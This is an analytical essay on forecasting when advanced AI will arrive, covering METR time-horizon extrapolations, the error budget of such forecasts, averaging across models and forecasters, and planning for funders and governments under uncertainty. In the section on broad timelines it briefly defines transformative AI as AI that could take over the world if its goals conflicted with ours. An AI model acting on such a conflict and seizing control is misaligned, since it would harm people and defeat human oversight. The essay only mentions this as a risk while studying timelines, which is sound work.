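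The best-known success is Kokotajlo's 2021 essay on what AI would look like up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judges it almost entirely right, though the judge co-wrote *AI 2027*. The essay's errors included predicting that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, which happened in 2022, and predicting a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen. People paid attention to the essay partly because it had turned out well, so it shows that someone could foresee much of the next few years, but not how often forecasters will succeed.

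Ajeya Cotra's forecast, which started from the computation in a human brain, had more mixed results. A retrospective quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* finds that she was close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing power would become. But she expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, and the retrospective puts the actual figure at 200%. Over five years, her rate would compound to a 3.7-fold gain, compared with 243-fold at the higher rate. Her figure came mainly from research on an old image-recognition task, where most of the easy improvements had already been made. She had said she was least sure about the algorithmic progress part of her forecast.

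## How wide an AI timeline should be

Forecasters' records are too short to show how wide a range of dates should be, so a forecaster has to build the range up from its separate sources of error. Suppose that she wants to know when the best AI system will reach a 50% time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. METR's table of January 2026 gives 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025. The target is 10,020 minutes, so the number of doublings left is

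log₂(10,020/320) = 4.97,

and the waiting time is 4.97 multiplied by the doubling time. METR's three doubling times of 88.6, 130.8 and 196.5 days therefore give February 2027, September 2027 and July 2028.

### Adding the errors one at a time

The table below starts from doubt about the growth rate and adds one more source of error in each row. The ranges are approximate and rest on four assumptions:

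- **Growth rate.** Assume an 80% chance that the true doubling time lies between 88.6 and 196.5 days, with 130.8 days in the middle.
- **Starting value.** METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, about one doubling either way. Assume that this error is independent of the error in the growth rate.
- **Future break.** Assume that lasting changes of pace arrive at random, once every seven years on average, and that a change is equally likely to double the pace or halve it.
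- **Meaning of the threshold.** Assume that a system which can really do a month of a programmer's work needs zero, two or five doublings beyond 167 hours, with equal probability. Two is roughly the cost of asking for 80% reliability instead of 50%, and five is roughly the gap that Naam found between benchmarks and research work at OpenAI.

| Source of error added | 80% range of dates | Width | Width from this source alone |
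|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate | February 2027 to July 2028 | 18 months | 18 months |
| Starting value | January 2027 to August 2028 | 19 months | 6 months |
| Future break | January 2027 to October 2028 | 22 months | 4 months |
| Meaning of the threshold | April 2027 to September 2030 | 41 months | 21 months |

Uncertainty in the starting value adds only a month because independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, and √(18² + 6²) is about 19. METR's later correction, which cut recent horizons by up to 20%, would delay the middle date by at most six weeks.

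Uncertainty about the threshold widens the range most, whether it is the only uncertainty included or is added after the others. It also moves the early end from January to April 2027, because the assumption allows only for thresholds above 167 hours, although the true threshold could be lower. A commenter on an AI Futures Project post argued that METR tests models with basic tools, and that better tools would let them complete longer tasks than their measured horizons suggest. One of the project's forecasters called the concern valid but probably small.

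The assumed spread of five doublings is smaller than the disagreement among forecasters. The AI Futures forecasters need to know the 80% horizon at which a system would be an automated coder. In the project's December 2025 model, Lifland's estimate was 125 years. The AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo cut his from three years to one in April 2026 because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. One year and 125 years are seven doublings apart, which is more than the distance from Claude Opus 4.5 to a one-month horizon. At 130.8 days per doubling, the choice between them moves the forecast date by two and a half years. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does.

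METR had timed people on just five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. Timing people on more of these tasks would help somewhat, but it would not show whether there is another flat stretch in difficulty among longer tasks, like the one Nguyen and Fithian found.

The estimate that a future break would have a small effect depends heavily on the assumed rate of one break every seven years. If breaks came every two years, they alone would produce a range of 24 months, wider than the range from the threshold. A record with one break since 2019 can't rule that rate out. Breaks also matter more for distant targets, because there is more time for one to occur.

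### Why the late side is longer

The waiting time is the number of doublings divided by the growth rate, so a drop in the growth rate lengthens the wait by more than an equal rise shortens it. At 2.8 doublings a year, 4.97 doublings take 21 months. One extra doubling a year shortens the wait to 16 months, while one fewer lengthens it to 33. With two extra the wait is 12 months, and with two fewer it is 75. The wait can't be shorter than zero, but a growth rate close to zero would make it centuries long.

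Slow progress may also slow down further. In a reply to a reader, one of the forecasters at the AI Futures Project explained that in their model, computing power and research staff grow more slowly in later years. If AI misses the early dates, the remaining progress has to come from these slower-growing inputs. He therefore expected that slower progress might leave the group less certain of the date, even with more data.

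Possible acceleration makes early dates more likely. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from 130.8 days, the one-month horizon arrives about four months sooner than with a constant doubling time, and a target ten doublings away arrives 15 months sooner. If each doubling instead takes 10% more time, the one-month horizon arrives five months later and the ten-doubling target 25 months later. A forecaster who takes both possibilities seriously puts more probability on the next year or two and has a longer late tail, with less probability on the dates in between.

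People disagree about how much weight acceleration deserves. Another reader of the project's post, a physicist, rejected Lifland's argument that the horizon must eventually become infinite. He pointed out that a software engineer does perhaps ten years of uninterrupted work in a career, so a system with a horizon well beyond that would already be superhuman. Since ordinary exponential growth can reach any finite horizon, acceleration isn't logically necessary, though it may still happen.

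### Averaging over models

Many forecasters choose the model that fits best and report only its range. Suppose the forecaster treats METR's three doubling times as three rival models and allows only for error in the starting value. The chance of a one-month horizon by the end of 2027 is almost 100% in the fast model, 95% in the middle one and 2% in the slow one. The fast model best fitted the AI systems of early 2026, so choosing it makes the target look almost certain. If she instead gives the fast, middle and slow models weights of 50%, 30% and 20% (again an assumption), the chance is 79%.

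She has to average the probabilities and not the dates. The average of the three dates is October 2027, which no model predicts and which hides how far apart they are. The variance of the combined forecast has two parts:

total variance = average variance within the models + variance between their predictions.

With equal weights, the typical error within a model is 78 days, and the three predictions have a standard deviation of 221 days. Disagreement between the models accounts for nearly 90% of the total variance, and a forecaster who keeps only the best model leaves out that entire share.

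Averaging across models makes sense when the data don't clearly favour one. The early 2026 measurements have such wide uncertainty intervals that the slow trend remains possible. The case for averaging is even stronger in the Bayesian reanalysis of METR's results, where four different curves fitted equally well.

Averaging has weaknesses too. The weights are partly a judgement, and a careless forecaster can widen any range by adding an implausible model. The average also misses any possibility that none of the models includes. For example, METR's three trends all assume constant growth, so no weighting of them can account for another break.

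### The case for broad timelines

Forethought's 2026 essay *Broad Timelines* argues that nearly everyone should hold a wide distribution over when transformative AI will arrive, instead of joining a camp that expects it soon or late. Transformative AI here means, roughly, AI that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours. The author's median is 2038, with an 80% range from three to a hundred years away.

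The essay argues for wide timelines mainly because well-informed people with different kinds of expertise give very different dates. A narrow range implies that almost none of them could be seeing something the forecaster has missed. The essay also points out that these people hold wide distributions themselves. Kokotajlo, known for early dates, thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, but gave only a 27% chance of its happening by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. Someone who hears only "four years" will probably imagine a range of three to five.

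In 2023, Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil (a co-founder of Mechanize who had worked at Epoch AI) each forecast when AI could replace 99% of the remote jobs of the time. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped a great deal. Forethought suggests that a mixture of the three would be a reasonable forecast. This applies model averaging to people's forecasts, and it works because all three answered the same question. A mixture of forecasts for general AI, automated coding and faster economic growth would be wide partly because those are three different events.

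Disagreement alone doesn't show how wide the mixture should be. Some experts have better evidence than others, and old forecasts may reflect evidence that the forecasters have since replaced. A very wide distribution can also score badly. If one forecaster gives an event a 20% chance and another gives it 50%, the first gets a better Brier score on average only if the true chance is below 35%. Forecasters who are very uncertain about AI timelines should therefore still move probability towards the near term when evidence of faster progress arrives.

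### Whether the methods that agree are independent

The case for a narrower, earlier range is that forecasts from different methods have moved towards earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues, in their review for the research organisation RAND, describe surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power as "multiple independent" approaches, and treat their common shift as a strong signal. If several methods with unrelated errors all pointed to the next few years, a forecaster could justify a much narrower range than any one of them supports alone.

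Their errors are related, however, because the forecasters behind them follow much the same news. The review also cites a European assessment as independent support, although that assessment examined the same evidence. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can produce correlated errors. They find the same circularity in investment, because the companies spending the most on AI also make some of the boldest forecasts.

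The AI Futures forecasters have added two methods to their original one for estimating how much effective computing power is needed to automate coding. They can now base the estimate on METR's time horizons, on how much AI speeds up programmers, or on company revenue. Because these are different kinds of data, agreement between them gives the forecast some support. But all three estimates go into the same model, so an error in how it treats computing power or research would affect all three results.

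The revisions of November 2026 also had a single source, METR's study of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues moved their dates to 2027 after the study. According to Zvi, the researcher Paul Christiano and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also updated their predictions in response to it. Because these revisions all followed one report, they add little to what it already contained.

Evidence from outside this circle is mixed. Company revenue growth supports the early dates, while Naam's figures for real research work and METR's November tests of judgement count against them. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor was not surprised by the weak results on open-ended tasks.

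Forecasters can also agree on the direction of change without agreeing on a date. If one moves from 2070 to 2047 and another from 2035 to 2030, both have moved earlier, but they still disagree by 17 years. In a table of how robust different signals are, Sarma and colleagues similarly rate the shift towards earlier dates as highly robust, along with investment and growth in computing power, but give specific dates and forecasts of economic impact a low rating.

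### Planning without a date

Analysts speak of deep uncertainty when the people involved in a decision can't agree on a model of the future or on the probabilities of its outcomes. They usually advise looking for a plan that does acceptably well in many futures, even if it isn't the best plan for any of them. One way to compare plans is by regret, the gap between what a plan achieves in a given future and what the best plan for that future would have achieved.

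Suppose a funder can pay for AI safety work that brings results within a year, a project that takes five years, or some of each. The values in the table are invented. In each column, splitting the money does better than the average of the other two options because the first half of each budget goes to the best projects.

| Plan | AI arrives in 2027 | 2032 | 2040 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
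| Quick work only | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Five-year project only | 0 | 15 | 30 | 10 |
| Half on each | 7 | 15 | 22 | 8 |

The split has the smallest maximum regret, which the funder can work out without any probabilities. She still has to decide which dates to include and how much each result is worth. If she cares about the average result instead, a rough forecast is enough, because the five-year project beats the split when arrival in 2040 is at least seven-eighths as likely as arrival in 2027.

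Forethought applies similar reasoning to writing a book, which takes about five years to have much influence. The author gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value and is worth writing if it would otherwise be at least 1.25 times as valuable as the best quick alternative. At a 70% chance, it would need to be 3.3 times as valuable. The essay adds that safety work may be worth more now because few people are doing it, so slow projects would need to be even more valuable to compete. The author guesses that if a five-to-ten-year project looks best before considering timelines, it would still be best about half the time after considering them.

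If advanced AI arrives later, a plan will also have to work under different conditions. By 2035, different governments and companies may be in charge, and AI may use other methods. A plan that relies on today's leading companies therefore also relies on AI arriving early. Zvi considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when nothing decisive happens in 2027.

Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to choose scenarios to plan for, as defence planners prepare for an invasion without first agreeing on its probability. They separate investments that are useful at any date, such as government staff who can test AI systems, from policies that make sense only on a particular timeline, such as strict near-term safety rules on a short timeline or a wait-and-see approach to jobs on a long one. For these policies, they advise planners to name in advance the observations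 that would make them reconsider, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or the automation of more than half of AI research.

Both triggers are hard to observe. METR considered measurements of horizons above 16 hours unreliable on the task set it used in early 2026, and only the companies know how much of their research AI does. The review also warns against tying automatic responses to such triggers, because AI has already passed several thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and no large change in policy followed. Planners can reduce this risk by agreeing beforehand on who will review the plan and how soon, while leaving the response open.

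The amount of warning matters as much as the choice of trigger. METR's measurements reach their limit at a horizon of 16 hours, which is 3.4 doublings short of one working month. A planner who used that limit as a trigger would have had about ten months' warning of a one-month horizon on the fast trend and 22 months' on the slow one. Any preparation that takes longer has to begin before the trigger. Sarma and colleagues give unemployment insurance and retraining as examples. Governments can wait for job losses before paying out, but they need years to pass the laws and build the systems.

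Waiting for forecasters to agree would use up this time, and they may disagree until the event happens. Acting early can also do harm. Premature rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, obstruct openly released models and discourage an unknowable amount of research. The harm is smallest for steps that a government can reverse or would want anyway, such as hiring technical staff and improving measurement, so it can take those steps now. It has more reason to hold back a restrictive rule until a trigger occurs, provided it has already drafted the rule and can bring it into force within ten months.
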